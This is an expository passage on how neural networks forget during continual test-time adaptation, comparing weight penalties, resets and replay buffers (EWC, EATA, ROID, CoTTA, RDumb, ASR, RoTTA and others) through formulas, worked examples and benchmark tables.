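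The second term acts like a spring that pulls each weight toward its old value. $F_i$ is the stiffness of the spring for weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.

The formula comes from treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. A probability distribution over the weights then holds everything the network learned from task A, and it serves as the prior for task B. That distribution is too complicated to compute, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve centred on $\theta_A^*$. The curve is narrow for weights that task A constrains tightly and wide for those it constrains loosely. Its narrowness is given by the Fisher information $F_i$, which near a minimum equals the curvature of the loss, or how steeply the error on A rises when the weight moves.

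The two-weight model from the discussion of interference shows the benefit of weighting the penalty by importance. Plain training on domain B moved the model's weights from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and worsened its prediction for domain A, whose input was (1, 0). For a linear model with squared error, a weight's importance is proportional to the square of its input, so for A the first weight has importance 1 and the second 0. With EWC, the first weight stays at 1 and the second moves freely to −1, which fits both domains exactly. If the penalty applied equally to both weights and counted as much as B's error, training would stop at (0.67, −0.33). The model would then predict 0.67 for A instead of 1, and 0.33 for B instead of 0.

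EWC does so well here because domain A uses only one of the weights. EWC stores one importance per weight and ignores interactions between weights. If A's input had been (1, 1), A would depend only on the sum of the weights, but EWC would treat both as equally important and resist every change, including changes that keep the sum the same.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They trained a network to read handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled in one fixed way, then in a second, then in a third. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier versions. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the first version better but kept the network from learning the second properly, while EWC let it learn both. On ten Atari games in sequence, a network without EWC never learned to play more than one game at a time, and one with EWC learned several.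 A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used shuffled and rotated digits and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

EATA applies the penalty to a stream without labels. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, first collect a small set of $Q$ unlabelled images from the source domain. The source model predicts a class $\hat{y}_q$ for each image $x_q$, and the importance of each weight is the average squared gradient of the loss on these predictions:

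$$\omega_i = \frac{1}{Q} \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(f_{\theta_S}(x_q), \hat{y}_q\big) \right)^2$$

Squaring stops positive and negative gradients from cancelling. If one weight has gradients of 0.3 and −0.1 on two images, its importance is the mean of their squares, 0.05. A weight with gradients of 0.02 and 0.01 has an importance of 0.00025, so the penalty resists moving the first weight 200 times as strongly. EATA computes the importances once, before the stream begins, and then adds $\beta \sum_i \omega_i (\theta_i - \theta_{S,i})^2$ to its entropy loss. It uses 2,000 images for this by default, though 300 gave stable results. Marsden and colleagues object that an operator may not have any images from the source domain.

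In a test on ImageNet-C without resets, Tent's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell rapidly towards 0% after the first three corruptions. EATA's clean accuracy stayed close to that of the unadapted model, and its error on each corruption was within 1.2 percentage points of the error of a version that was reset for each corruption. However, Niu and colleagues let the networks keep adapting while measuring clean accuracy, so the result shows that EATA could still handle clean images after seeing some of them. This is weaker evidence of retention than a test with frozen weights.

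How well the penalty works depends heavily on its strength. On CCC-Hard, the hardest level of the long CCC benchmark, Press and colleagues measured 8.7% accuracy for EATA, but Lim and colleagues measured 0.8%, which is below the frozen source model. On the shorter concatenated ImageNet-C stream, Lim's version did better, with 47.8% against 41.8% for Press's. A weaker penalty in Lim's version would produce this pattern, and Press and colleagues got the same result when they lowered their own penalty.

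### Averaging with the source weights

ROID, the method that Marsden and colleagues proposed, needs no source images. After each update, it mixes in a small share of the source weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_S$$

The formula resembles the update of a slow teacher, but it always pulls the weights back toward the fixed source model, whereas a teacher follows a student that can drift anywhere. It moves every weight back by the same fraction of its distance from the source. A uniform pull like this failed on the shuffled digits, but it may work better on corrupted photographs because fog probably requires a smaller change to the source model than a new arrangement of pixels does.

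The mixing limits how far errors can move the weights. When Marsden and colleagues added it to Tent, they set the mixing rate to five times the learning rate, presumably meaning that $1-\alpha$ was 0.005 at a learning rate of 0.001. Even if every update pushed in the same direction, the weights could then move no further from the source than the combined length of about 200 updates. The drawback is that useful changes, such as adaptation to fog, fade as fast as mistakes do, with half of any change gone after 138 steps. In their experiment on single corruptions, the mixing prevented the large losses on other corruptions and most of the forgetting on clean images, and the network still adapted well.

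ROID also gives more weight to confident and varied predictions, so averaging alone doesn't explain its results. In the runs by Lim and colleagues, ROID reached 12.5% on CCC-Hard, while ETA, which is EATA without the penalty, reached 0.3%.

CMF (Lee and Chang, 2024) updates the stored source model with the current one instead of keeping it fixed, which gives the adapting model more room to learn. The update is inspired by the Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity by combining predictions with noisy measurements. Over 20 visits to four ImageNet-C corruptions, CMF's average accuracy was 39.4%, compared with 38.0% for ROID. But its accuracy fell to 0.9% on CCC-Hard, probably because the stored model picked up errors from the adapting one.

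### Restoring random weights

CoTTA restores weights at random. After each gradient step, it draws a mask $M$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, separately for each weight, and sets

$$W_{t+1} \leftarrow M \odot W_S + (1 - M) \odot W_{t+1}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Weights with a 1 in the mask return to their source values, and the others keep their trained values. Wang and colleagues used $p = 0.01$.

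After $n$ steps, a share of $1 - 0.99^n$ of the weights has been restored to source values at least once. That share is 39% after one corruption of the CIFAR10-C stream (50 steps) and passes half after 69 steps. By the end of the 750-step stream, only one weight in 2,000 has never been restored. Restored weights start training again at once, so the network always mixes weights that have trained for different lengths of time since they were last restored, about 100 steps on average.

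On average, restoration has the same effect as ROID's mixing with $\alpha = 0.99$, since the expected value of each weight is 1% source and 99% current. But restoration moves a few weights all the way back, while ROID moves all of them slightly. CoTTA's teacher then smooths out the random jumps that restoration causes. On CIFAR10-C, adding restoration to the teacher and augmentations improved results.

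The same arithmetic applies to the driving network, whose fog score hardly changed over ten rounds. Between two visits to fog, it processed 1,200 images of night, rain and snow, one at a time. The chance that a weight went unrestored for that long is about six in a million, so the student kept practically none of what it had learned in fog. If the teacher used the common factor of 0.999, its weights from the end of the fog still made up about 30% of the average. The source model was also almost as good in fog. CoTTA's steady score therefore mostly shows that it stayed close to a good source model and readapted quickly.

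CoTTA collapsed on CCC when Press and colleagues restored 0.1% of its weights per step, a rate that takes 693 steps to restore half of them. Their result doesn't show whether CoTTA would also have collapsed at the stronger 1% setting.

### Resetting everything

RDumb resets all trained weights to their source values every 1,000 steps instead of restoring them gradually, so errors cannot accumulate for longer than that. Between resets, it trains as ETA does. With batches of 64, it resets every 64,000 images, or about 117 times in a full CCC run. Press and colleagues chose the interval using corruption types outside the standard 15.

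RDumb's lead in the original CCC comparison did not depend on the network. Of nine networks tested on CCC-Medium, RDumb beat EATA on seven and came within half a point of it on the other two.

Lim and colleagues measured the effect of RDumb's resets by comparing accuracy over the ten batches before and after each one. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average. The other 40% lowered it by 11.6 points on average, more than RDumb's overall accuracy of 9.8% in that test. These harmful resets interrupted the model when it was doing unusually well, and it then took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier level. Lim and colleagues conclude that recovery takes up 20% of the time, but the 214-batch average covers only the harmful resets, so the share is closer to 9%.

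### Choosing when and where to reset

Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), the method Lim and colleagues proposed in 2026, resets when the predictions become too narrow and usually resets only part of the network. It runs on top of another method, such as ETA or ROID, and works as follows:

1. It averages the network's raw class scores over the batch, converts the averages into probabilities $\hat{p}_c$, and computes the concentration score

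$$C_t = \sum_c \hat{p}_c \log \hat{p}_c$$

This is entropy with the sign reversed. With 1,000 classes, it is −6.91 when the probabilities are all equal and 0 when one class has all the probability.

2. It compares the score with a running baseline $\bar{C}$. If the score is no higher than the baseline, the baseline moves slightly towards it:

$$\bar{C}_t = \mu\,\bar{C}_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\,C_t$$

3. If $C_t > \bar{C}_{t-1}$, it triggers a reset. The share of layers it resets grows with the size of the excess:

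$$r_t = r_0 + \lambda_r\,(C_t - \bar{C}_{t-1})$$

The method counts layers backwards from the output. For ResNet-50, $r_0 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_r = 20$, so at least half the layers return to their source weights, and all of them do if the excess reaches 0.025.

4. It sets the baseline back to a high starting value, −6.21 for 1,000 classes, which gives the network time to adapt before another reset.

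5. Throughout, a recovery penalty pulls important weights towards the values they had in earlier periods of adaptation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_u + \lambda_F \sum_i \bar{F}_i\,(\theta_i - \bar{\theta}_i)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the loss of the underlying method.

ASR's penalty has the same form as EATA's, but it pulls the model towards $\bar{\theta}$, an average of adapted weights, instead of the source weights. Between two resets, ASR averages the weights and their squared gradients equally over all steps. At each reset, it adds the result to a long-term average with a weight of 10%. Favouring recent steps would give the most influence to the weights just before a reset, when they are most likely to be corrupted.

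The source model also helps set the penalty's strength. ASR runs it on every batch and records $\phi_t$, the share of images on which the source and current models disagree. The penalty's coefficient is $5\phi_t^2$, which is 1.25 when they disagree on half the images and about 4 when they disagree on 90%. The same share controls how fast the baseline moves. On a large shift, where pseudo-labels are less reliable, the penalty gets stronger and the baseline moves more slowly.

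Under these rules, between resets the baseline can only fall, because it updates only when the score is at or below it. It approaches the recent scores until an ordinary fluctuation pushes the score above it. ASR must therefore reset some networks that are not close to collapse. That appears to do little harm, since in one test Lim and colleagues got better accuracy when they lowered the threshold and caused more false alarms. Delaying resets by requiring the score to exceed the baseline by 0.01 reduced average accuracy on the four recurring corruptions from 41.6% to 38.1% with ROID, and from 36.9% to 28.3% with ETA.

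The table compares ways of extending ROID. The last three columns show results on a stream that repeats Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise and reduced contrast 20 times. ReservoirTTA, a competing method, keeps separate parameters for different domains.

| Accuracy (%) | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard | First visit | 20th visit | Mean of 20 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, frozen | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.27 | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.1 |
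| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.48 | 35.32 | 38.02 | 38.0 |
| ROID with RDumb | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.41 | 35.60 | 35.75 | 37.2 |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA | 50.9 | 40.9 | 13.71 | 31.54 | 37.09 | 36.8 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.21 | 35.66 | 42.96 | 41.6 |

ASR had the highest accuracy at every level of CCC. On CCC-Hard, its accuracy was 6.8 percentage points higher than RDumb's, which Lim and colleagues report as a 44% gain. They tuned ASR's settings on 5% of one CCC-Hard run, which may favour it somewhat at that level. ASR takes about 0.20 seconds per batch, compared with 0.125 for ROID.

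On the recurring stream, comparing the first visit with the last is unfair to RDumb. Each visit takes 316 steps, so the sixth reset, at step 6,000, came four steps before the end of the 19th visit. The 20th visit therefore started from almost unchanged source weights and scored about the same as the first. Between the first and last visits, RDumb reached 38.5%. The averages are a better guide, and by that measure RDumb is still slightly behind plain ROID, and ASR is well ahead of both.

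ROID gained nearly three points by its third visit and then levelled off at about 38%, as expected of a method that keeps pulling its weights back to the source. ASR was still improving late in the stream. When ASR was used with ETA instead of ROID, it did worse than plain ETA on each of the first seven visits before moving ahead.

### Does timing or scope matter more?

Lim and colleagues changed one part of ASR at a time to find out which mattered, using a single CCC run at each level.

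| Version of ROID | CCC-Hard (%) | Mean of three levels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 11.8 | 33.9 |
| Complete ASR | 21.4 | 38.3 |
| Reset every 20,000 steps instead of on the trigger | 17.2 | 35.9 |
| Trigger resets all layers | 16.0 | 35.4 |
| Trigger always resets the last 50% of layers | 20.8 | 37.9 |
| Trigger always resets the last 20% of layers | 16.8 | 35.4 |
| No recovery penalty | 20.2 | 37.8 |

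The timing and scope of resets contribute about equally, with scope slightly ahead. Most of the benefit of scope comes from sparing the first half of the network, and adjusting the share that is reset to the severity of the problem adds only about half a point. The 20% version resets too little, presumably leaving corrupted layers in place.

Of the four fixed intervals the researchers tried, 20,000 steps worked best. An interval of 1,000 steps suits RDumb but reduced this version's score on CCC-Hard to 1.1%. Fixed intervals also do worse when the stream is irregular. In a version of CCC-Hard where each stage lasted a random length of time, ROID scored 16.5% without resets, 16.0% with RDumb and 21.6% with ASR.

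### Other signals for a reset

A narrow set of predictions is one warning sign, and two other methods from 2026 watch for different ones. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, looks for sudden changes in the network's outputs. One version tracks a running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the entropy $H(p_t)$ and declares a drift when

$$\frac{|H(p_t) - \mu_t|}{\sigma_t} > k$$

A $k$ of 2.5 worked best in the tests. Another version replaces entropy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current class probabilities are from a reference distribution. Either signal can trigger a full reset or a soft one, which mixes the current weights with the source weights.

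On the first million images of CCC-Medium streams, RDumb's accuracy was 41.6%. RDumb++ reached 44.2% with the entropy signal and full resets, and 43.8% with the divergence signal. These gains of 2.6 and 2.1 points are smaller than the 3 to 5 points claimed in the paper's text. Nearly all the advantage came from the fastest streams, where the entropy version led by 5.7 points, compared with 0.5 on the slowest. A drift score can also rise because the images have changed, even if the model is working properly. It rises even when the images get easier, because the formula also counts a fall in entropy. RDumb++ therefore partly detects new domains, and resetting the model at each new domain had already helped Tent on CIFAR10-C.

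Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-Timescale Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, use a signal that separates changes in the model from changes in the data. They run the current and the previous version of the model on the same images and look for label flips, images to which the two versions give different classes. Their measure gives more weight to flips where the new prediction is confident and more confident than the old one. They noticed that resets helped most just after the measure began to rise sharply. Their method, ABR, therefore finds the lowest point of the smoothed measure so far and triggers when the average slope since then exceeds a threshold:

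$$\frac{LF_t - LF_{\min}}{t - t_{\min}} > \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{t - t_{\min}}}$$

It then mixes the source weights with the current ones:

$$\theta_t = \lambda_t\,\theta_S + (1-\lambda_t)\,\theta_{t-1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{LF_t}{LF_t + LF_{\min}}$$

If the measure has tripled since its lowest point, the source weights make up 75% of the mixture. They always make up more than half, because the trigger requires the measure to have risen.

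ABR, which builds on EATA, scored higher than RDumb at every level of CCC, with 51.4% against 49.3% on CCC-Easy, 43.7% against 38.9% on CCC-Medium, and 12.7% against 9.6% on CCC-Hard. The two methods differ in the timing and extent of their resets, so the gain can't be attributed to either difference alone. ASR built on EATA scored 50.4%, 40.8% and 16.2% in Lim and colleagues' runs, which would put ABR ahead on the two easier levels. But this ranking is uncertain because plain EATA's scores differ so much between the two sets of runs.

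### What a reset throws away

A full reset removes all forgetting on the source domain, because the model is the source model again. For an earlier domain $j$, such as fog, forgetting becomes $E_j(\theta_S) - E_j(\theta_j)$, which is everything the model gained by adapting to it. On the recurring stream, for example, RDumb reset soon after the fourth visit began, and its accuracy fell from 38.3% on the third visit to 35.1% on the fourth, slightly below its accuracy on the first. When the source weights are the anchor, penalties, averaging and random restoration also give up adaptation to earlier domains to preserve performance on the source, but more gradually.

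Partial resets are meant to avoid this by returning only the parts of the network most likely to be corrupted. The best evidence for them comes from CCC-Hard, where ASR scored 20.8% when it always reset the last half of the layers and 16.0% when it reset all of them with the same trigger, so the early layers must have held something useful. The recovery penalty adds a smaller benefit, raising average accuracy on the recurring stream from 41.0% to 41.6%.

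Mishra's results, by contrast, favour full resets, which beat soft ones by about two points with either signal. The soft resets did no better than RDumb. However, a separate test in the same paper reports 44.3% for a soft reset, so the paper's figures for soft resets are inconsistent. Soft resets and ASR are both partial, but a soft reset moves every layer part of the way back to its source weights and leaves some damage throughout the model, whereas ASR fully resets the later layers and leaves the early ones unchanged. If the damage is concentrated near the output, as Lim and colleagues assume, fully resetting the later layers should work better.

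None of these experiments tested frozen copies on earlier domains, so it is unclear how much of ASR's steady improvement comes from remembering particular domains. Three of the four corruptions in the recurring stream are kinds of noise, and what the early layers learn from one probably helps with the others. A network could improve on all four by handling noise better in general, without retaining anything specific to each. A stream that alternated between noise, fog and motion blur would be a harder test of whether the layers that ASR spares can hold knowledge of several dissimilar domains.

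## Replaying stored examples

A saved copy of the source weights contains nothing the model learned about fog after release, but a saved image of fog can go back into training at any time. Replay keeps a small store of examples, the replay buffer, and mixes some of them into each later update. If $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the incoming batch and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient on the stored examples, the step becomes

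$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,(g_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{old}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the stored examples count. For a small step, the loss on the stored examples then changes by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx -\alpha \left( g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + \lambda \|g_{\text{old}}\|^2 \right)$$

The product $g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$ is negative when old and new examples pull the weights in conflicting directions. Suppose it is −0.3 and the squared length of $g_{\text{old}}$ is 0.5. Without replay, the step raises the old loss by $0.3\alpha$. With $\lambda = 1$, it lowers the old loss by $0.2\alpha$. While the model fits the stored examples perfectly, $g_{\text{old}}$ is zero, so replay affects the update only once that fit gets worse.

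Replay also changes where training ends up. In the two-weight model from the interference discussion, training on A and B together ends at (1, −1), which fits both, instead of (0.5, −0.5). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for a model that mixes an old component with a new one. When the model trains on new data alone, the old component's share is zero at the optimum, even though the model could represent both. Mixing old samples into the training data moves that optimum.

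### What each kind of example protects

The benefit depends on what the buffer holds and on where the training targets come from.

- Labelled source examples, which the operator saves before release, protect the source model's knowledge. Their labels are correct, so they also counter error accumulation. They contain no fog.
- Labelled examples of past domains protect those domains directly, but a model that adapts to an unlabelled stream never has any.
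- Past test inputs do come from the domains the model has met, but they carry only pseudo-labels. If the buffer keeps the prediction the model made while it was adapted to fog, later training can pull the model back towards that prediction. If the current model labels the image afresh at every step, the target reflects whatever the model has forgotten in the meantime.

### Reservoir sampling

A stream can run for millions of inputs and a buffer may have room for 64, so some rule has to decide what stays. Reservoir sampling, which Jeffrey Vitter analysed in a 1985 paper, keeps a uniformly random sample of everything so far without knowing how long the stream will be. For a buffer with $M$ places:

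1. Store the first $M$ inputs.
2. When input number $n$ arrives, draw a random whole number $j$ from 1 to $n$.
3. If $j \le M$, put the new input in place $j$ and discard the one that was there. Otherwise discard the new input.

The new input enters with probability $M/n$. An input already in the buffer loses its place with probability $1/n$, so if its chance of being there was $M/(n-1)$ before this step, it is now

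$$\frac{M}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{M}{n}$$

Every input therefore has the same chance of being in the buffer, whether it arrived first or last. After ten domains of 5,000 inputs each, a buffer of 64 holds each input with probability 64/50,000 and contains an average of 6.4 inputs from each domain. The chance that a particular domain has none is about 0.1%. After a hundred domains of the same size, the average is 0.64, and a particular domain is more likely than not to have none.

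An average of 6.4 images per domain is too few to represent 100 classes, let alone ImageNet's 1,000. A buffer that keeps only the newest 64 inputs is worse at preserving earlier domains, because 64 consecutive night images replace every stored fog image.

### RoTTA's rule: class, age and uncertainty

A car's camera on a motorway records hundreds of vehicles in a row and hardly any pedestrians. Training on this sequence biases the model towards the common classes, and a buffer that samples the stream uniformly has the same imbalance. Class-balanced storage gives each class an equal share of the buffer. Without labels, it has to use the model's predicted classes.

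RoTTA adds age and uncertainty to class balance. Yuan, Xie and Li, in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, designed it for streams in which the domain changes and images of the same class also tend to arrive together. Each stored image has a score

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-A/N}} + \frac{U}{\log C}$$

where $A$ is its age, counted in inputs since it arrived, $N$ is the buffer's capacity, $U$ is the entropy of the prediction and $C$ is the number of classes. A high score marks an image for removal. When a new image arrives, the rule works as follows:

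1. If its predicted class holds fewer than $N/C$ images and the buffer has a free place, RoTTA stores the image.
2. If the class is below its share but the buffer is full, the image competes with the highest-scoring image in the largest class.
3. If the class already has its share, the image competes with the highest-scoring image in its own class.
4. The new image takes the place if its score is lower. Otherwise RoTTA discards it.

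With 64 places and ten classes, a new image with an entropy of 0.4 scores 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67. An image that arrived 640 inputs ago with an entropy of 0.05 scores 1.02. The new image would need an entropy above about 1.2, more than half the maximum of 2.3, to have the worse (higher) score.

Some old images do survive, for instance when their class stops appearing. RoTTA then gives them little weight in training. It multiplies each image's loss by

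$$E(A) = \frac{e^{-A/N}}{1 + e^{-A/N}}$$

which is 0.5 for a new image, 0.27 at an age of 64 and 0.007 at an age of 320. A CIFAR10-C domain lasts 10,000 images, so fog stops mattering within the first few percent of the next domain. The targets also come from the current teacher, which labels the stored images again at each step. Yuan and colleagues intended the buffer to be a snapshot of the present distribution. They argue that old samples have limited value and may even hinder adaptation.

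The design steadies current adaptation. The table shows the online error over the 15 corruptions when classes arrive in clumps.

| Error (%) | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, frozen | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| CoTTA | 83.2 | 52.2 |
| RoTTA | 25.2 | 35.0 |
| RoTTA without the buffer | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| RoTTA with statistics from each batch | 75.4 | 51.3 |
| RoTTA with entropy minimisation instead of its teacher and age weights | 78.2 | 95.0 |

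Without the buffer, RoTTA is no better than the frozen model. But the methods in the last two rows also have the buffer and fail badly, so class-balanced storage is not enough by itself. A method also needs normalisation statistics that don't follow each lopsided batch, which RoTTA gets from a running average over the buffer. None of these figures measures retention, and RoTTA collapsed despite its buffer when Hoang and colleagues repeated the corruptions 20 times.

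### Comparing storage rules

Most methods come with their own buffer, which makes it hard to tell whether a gain comes from the storage rule or the training method. In *GoTTA be Diverse*, Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues (2026) separated the two by running the same adaptation methods with different storage rules. Their main stream goes through CIFAR10-C without resetting the model, again with images of the same class arriving together.

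They also proposed rules that avoid storing near-duplicates. One rule, FPS, compares a new image with the most similar stored image of the same predicted class. If the class is full, the new image can replace that stored image only if the stored one is older or less certain by RoTTA's score. The new image must also differ from every remaining image in its class by more than a small threshold.

The table shows online accuracy for RoTTA and for a method that only computes normalisation statistics from the buffer. The frozen source model scores 56.5%.

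| Accuracy (%) | Statistics only, 32 places | Statistics only, 64 places | RoTTA, 32 places | RoTTA, 64 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 24.8 | 24.8 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Newest images | 72.6 | 76.1 | 68.9 | 75.5 |
| Reservoir sampling | 50.5 | 64.9 | 40.3 | 57.7 |
| Reservoir sampling within each predicted class | 72.5 | 76.6 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| RoTTA's rule | 71.5 | 75.5 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| FPS | 76.1 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 75.5 |

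With a memory of 32 images, keeping the newest ones beats reservoir sampling by at least 22 points. One likely reason is the age of the images in the reservoir. By the tenth corruption, about nine tenths of them come from the earlier nine, so their statistics do not fit the current images. Alhuwaider and colleagues instead argue that the reservoir is unrepresentative because the stream is clumped, but a random sample of the whole stream should have a better mix of classes than the last 32 images. Age can't fully explain the gap either, because reservoir sampling within each predicted class did about as well as keeping the newest images.

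The ranking is weak evidence about forgetting, because online accuracy favours a buffer full of recent images. Reservoir sampling is the rule most likely to have kept examples of the first corruption, but nobody retested the models on that corruption.

FPS is about four points ahead with 32 places, but this advantage disappears with 64, where four of the rules are within about one point of each other. FPS compares the model's class probabilities rather than how the images look, so two very different pictures count as duplicates if the model is sure both are deer. On ImageNet-C, with 64 places for 1,000 classes and a reset after each corruption, RoTTA had the same accuracy, 38.65%, with a related diversity rule called CDS as with its own rule.

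Very small buffers lowered accuracy. RoTTA reached 50.2% without a buffer, but only 17.5% to 39.3% with a buffer of eight examples, depending on the storage rule. Tent, CoTTA and EATA, which are unsuited to clumped classes, stayed below 25% with every storage rule, less than half the accuracy of the frozen model.

### Replaying labelled source images

Robust Mean Teacher (RMT), described earlier, can optionally replay source data. At each step it draws a random batch of labelled source images and adds the cross-entropy on that batch to its other losses with equal weight. Döbler and colleagues expect replay to stabilise training on pseudo-labels and to keep the model close to weights that work on the source domain, which it may encounter again.

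Replay lowered the average error on all five of their datasets. The error fell from 14.5% to 13.9% on CIFAR10-C, from 29.0% to 27.6% on CIFAR100-C and from 59.8% to 57.9% on ImageNet-C. The gain was larger on changed brightness, the corruption closest to clean images, where the ImageNet-C error fell from 42.9% to 38.2%. On impulse noise, however, it rose from 69.9% to 71.1%. We would expect this if replaying source images mainly protects accuracy on inputs that resemble them. The protection was incomplete, since recomputing the statistics without any training gives a lower error on changed brightness, 34.9%.

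With correct labels in every update, RMT could also make several updates on each batch. Making four instead of one lowered its CIFAR10-C error to 12.5%, whereas Döbler and colleagues note that extra updates usually worsen the results of methods that don't use source data.

RMT draws on the whole source training set by default, though 1% of it already helps. AR-TTA needs only 2,000 labelled source images, with the same number from each class. Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues (2023), in *AR-TTA*, pair each test image $x^T$ with a stored one $x^S$ and blend the two pictures and their labels:

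$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x^T + (1-\lambda)\,x^S, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda \hat{y}^T + (1-\lambda)\,y^S$$

Here $\hat{y}^T$ is the slow teacher's pseudo-label, $y^S$ is the true label of the stored image, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.7 and the stored image shows a truck, the student trains on a picture that is 70% test image and 30% truck image, and the teacher's pseudo-label makes up 70% of the target. The blending dilutes wrong pseudo-labels. It also keeps the batch at its original size, so replay added less than 1% to AR-TTA's running time, whereas replay roughly tripled RMT's running time.

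AR-TTA also blends the source model's normalisation statistics with those of the current batch, giving the batch more weight when the two differ more. This matters on driving data, where Sójka and colleagues tested the methods with batches of ten. CLAD-C has 17,092 real images in chronological order, with changes of place, weather and light. SHIFT-C has 380,667 images from a driving simulator. The source model for SHIFT-C was trained on clear daytime scenes, and the stream then covers 14 other combinations of weather and time of day.

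| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR10-C | CLAD-C | SHIFT-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, frozen | 56.5 | 81.3 | 93.5 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 75.0 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| CoTTA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.4 |
| RMT without replay | 77.6 | 75.1 | 92.2 |
| RMT with replay | 83.1 | 75.3 | 95.9 |
| AR-TTA without replay | 77.3 | 83.9 | 92.4 |
| AR-TTA with replay | 78.8 | 83.7 | 94.8 |

On SHIFT-C, adding replay raised both methods from below the frozen model's accuracy to above it. The accuracy averaged over classes, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, rose even more for AR-TTA, from 83.5% to 90.2%. A class-balanced buffer keeps supplying examples of classes that rarely appear in the stream.

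On CLAD-C, replay made almost no difference to overall accuracy. AR-TTA's lead there comes from the blended statistics, which raised the accuracy of a plain slow teacher from 71.1% to 83.8%. Adding replay without blended images lowered that teacher's accuracy, whether or not the statistics were blended. The shift in CLAD-C is mild, and the frozen model already handles it fairly well, so there was less forgetting for replay to prevent.

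Buffer size hardly affected accuracy, which was about the same with 500 stored images as with 10,000 and fell slightly on CIFAR10-C with only 100. A few hundred images seem to be enough to keep a model close to what it already knows. They can't be used to check whether it retained anything about an earlier domain in the stream, because the buffer holds only clear daytime scenes, even after the car has driven in fog for a long time.

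### Labelled examples of past domains

If labels are available throughout, the buffer can hold correctly labeled examples of every domain. Experience replay, the standard method, trains at each step on a batch from the current domain and a batch from the buffer, using the true labels for both. Reservoir sampling is a common way to fill the buffer because it doesn't require knowing where a domain begins or ends.

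Dark experience replay, which Buzzega and colleagues introduced in 2020, also stores the network's raw class scores $z$ from the time it saw the example. Later training penalises any departure from them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \alpha \,\| z - h_\theta(x) \|^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the present output for the stored input $x$ and $\alpha$ is now the weight of the penalty. An extended version adds the ordinary loss on the stored label. The old scores hold more information than the label does. They record, for example, that the network found a certain deer somewhat similar to a horse, and keeping such details helps preserve the network's behaviour on images outside the buffer. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of target for text. Holding the model's predictions on old data constant led to the least forgetting, but training on the old text itself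 was only slightly behind.

Stored outputs could in principle help with an unlabelled stream too, because they preserve the targets the model produced while it was adapted to fog. Those targets would include the model's mistakes.

*Forget Forgetting* (2025) tested different amounts of replay on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. As the buffer grew, forgetting fell drastically but did not vanish, and the network became worse at learning new tasks. A very large buffer is nearly the same as having all the old data, so old examples dominate the gradient. For example, if a trainer stores nine domains in full and draws each batch evenly from those and a new domain of the same size, only 10% of the batch is new.

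Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) proved in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* that even with full replay of all past data, a network can still forget a task whose useful signal is weak compared with the noise that accumulates from later tasks. Learning the tasks with the strongest signal first can help prevent this, but a deployed model can't choose the order, which depends on the weather.

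### When replay increases forgetting

*Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on a few old examples can make a model forget more of the old task, even when the model is linear, the data has no noise and one solution fits every task.

Three examples are enough to make their argument. The model is linear, with three weights that start at (0, 0, 0). The old data contain the inputs $x_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $x_2 = (1, 1, 1)$, both with target 0, which the model already predicts correctly. The new task has the input $x_3 = (0, 0, 1)$ with target 1.

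Without replay, training changes only the third weight and ends at (0, 0, 1). The prediction for $x_1$ is still correct, but the squared error on $x_2$ is 1. If the trainer replays $x_2$, the weights must also add up to zero, and the nearest solution is (−0.5, −0.5, 1). Replay corrects the prediction for $x_2$ but introduces a squared error of 0.25 on $x_1$.

That is an improvement if $x_1$ and $x_2$ count equally. But suppose the model has learned ten earlier tasks that all contain $x_1$, and only one also contains $x_2$. The average forgetting per task is then 0.1 without replay and 0.25 with it. As the number of tasks grows, forgetting tends to zero without replay and stays at 0.25 with it. Replaying $x_1$ as well would remove all the error, at (0, −1, 1).

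This example relies on an unlucky choice of what to replay, but Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also proved that for some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. This happens because interference is greatest when the angle between tasks is 45°. In these cases, replaying a few examples moves the effective angle between what the model has learned and what it is now learning closer to 45°.

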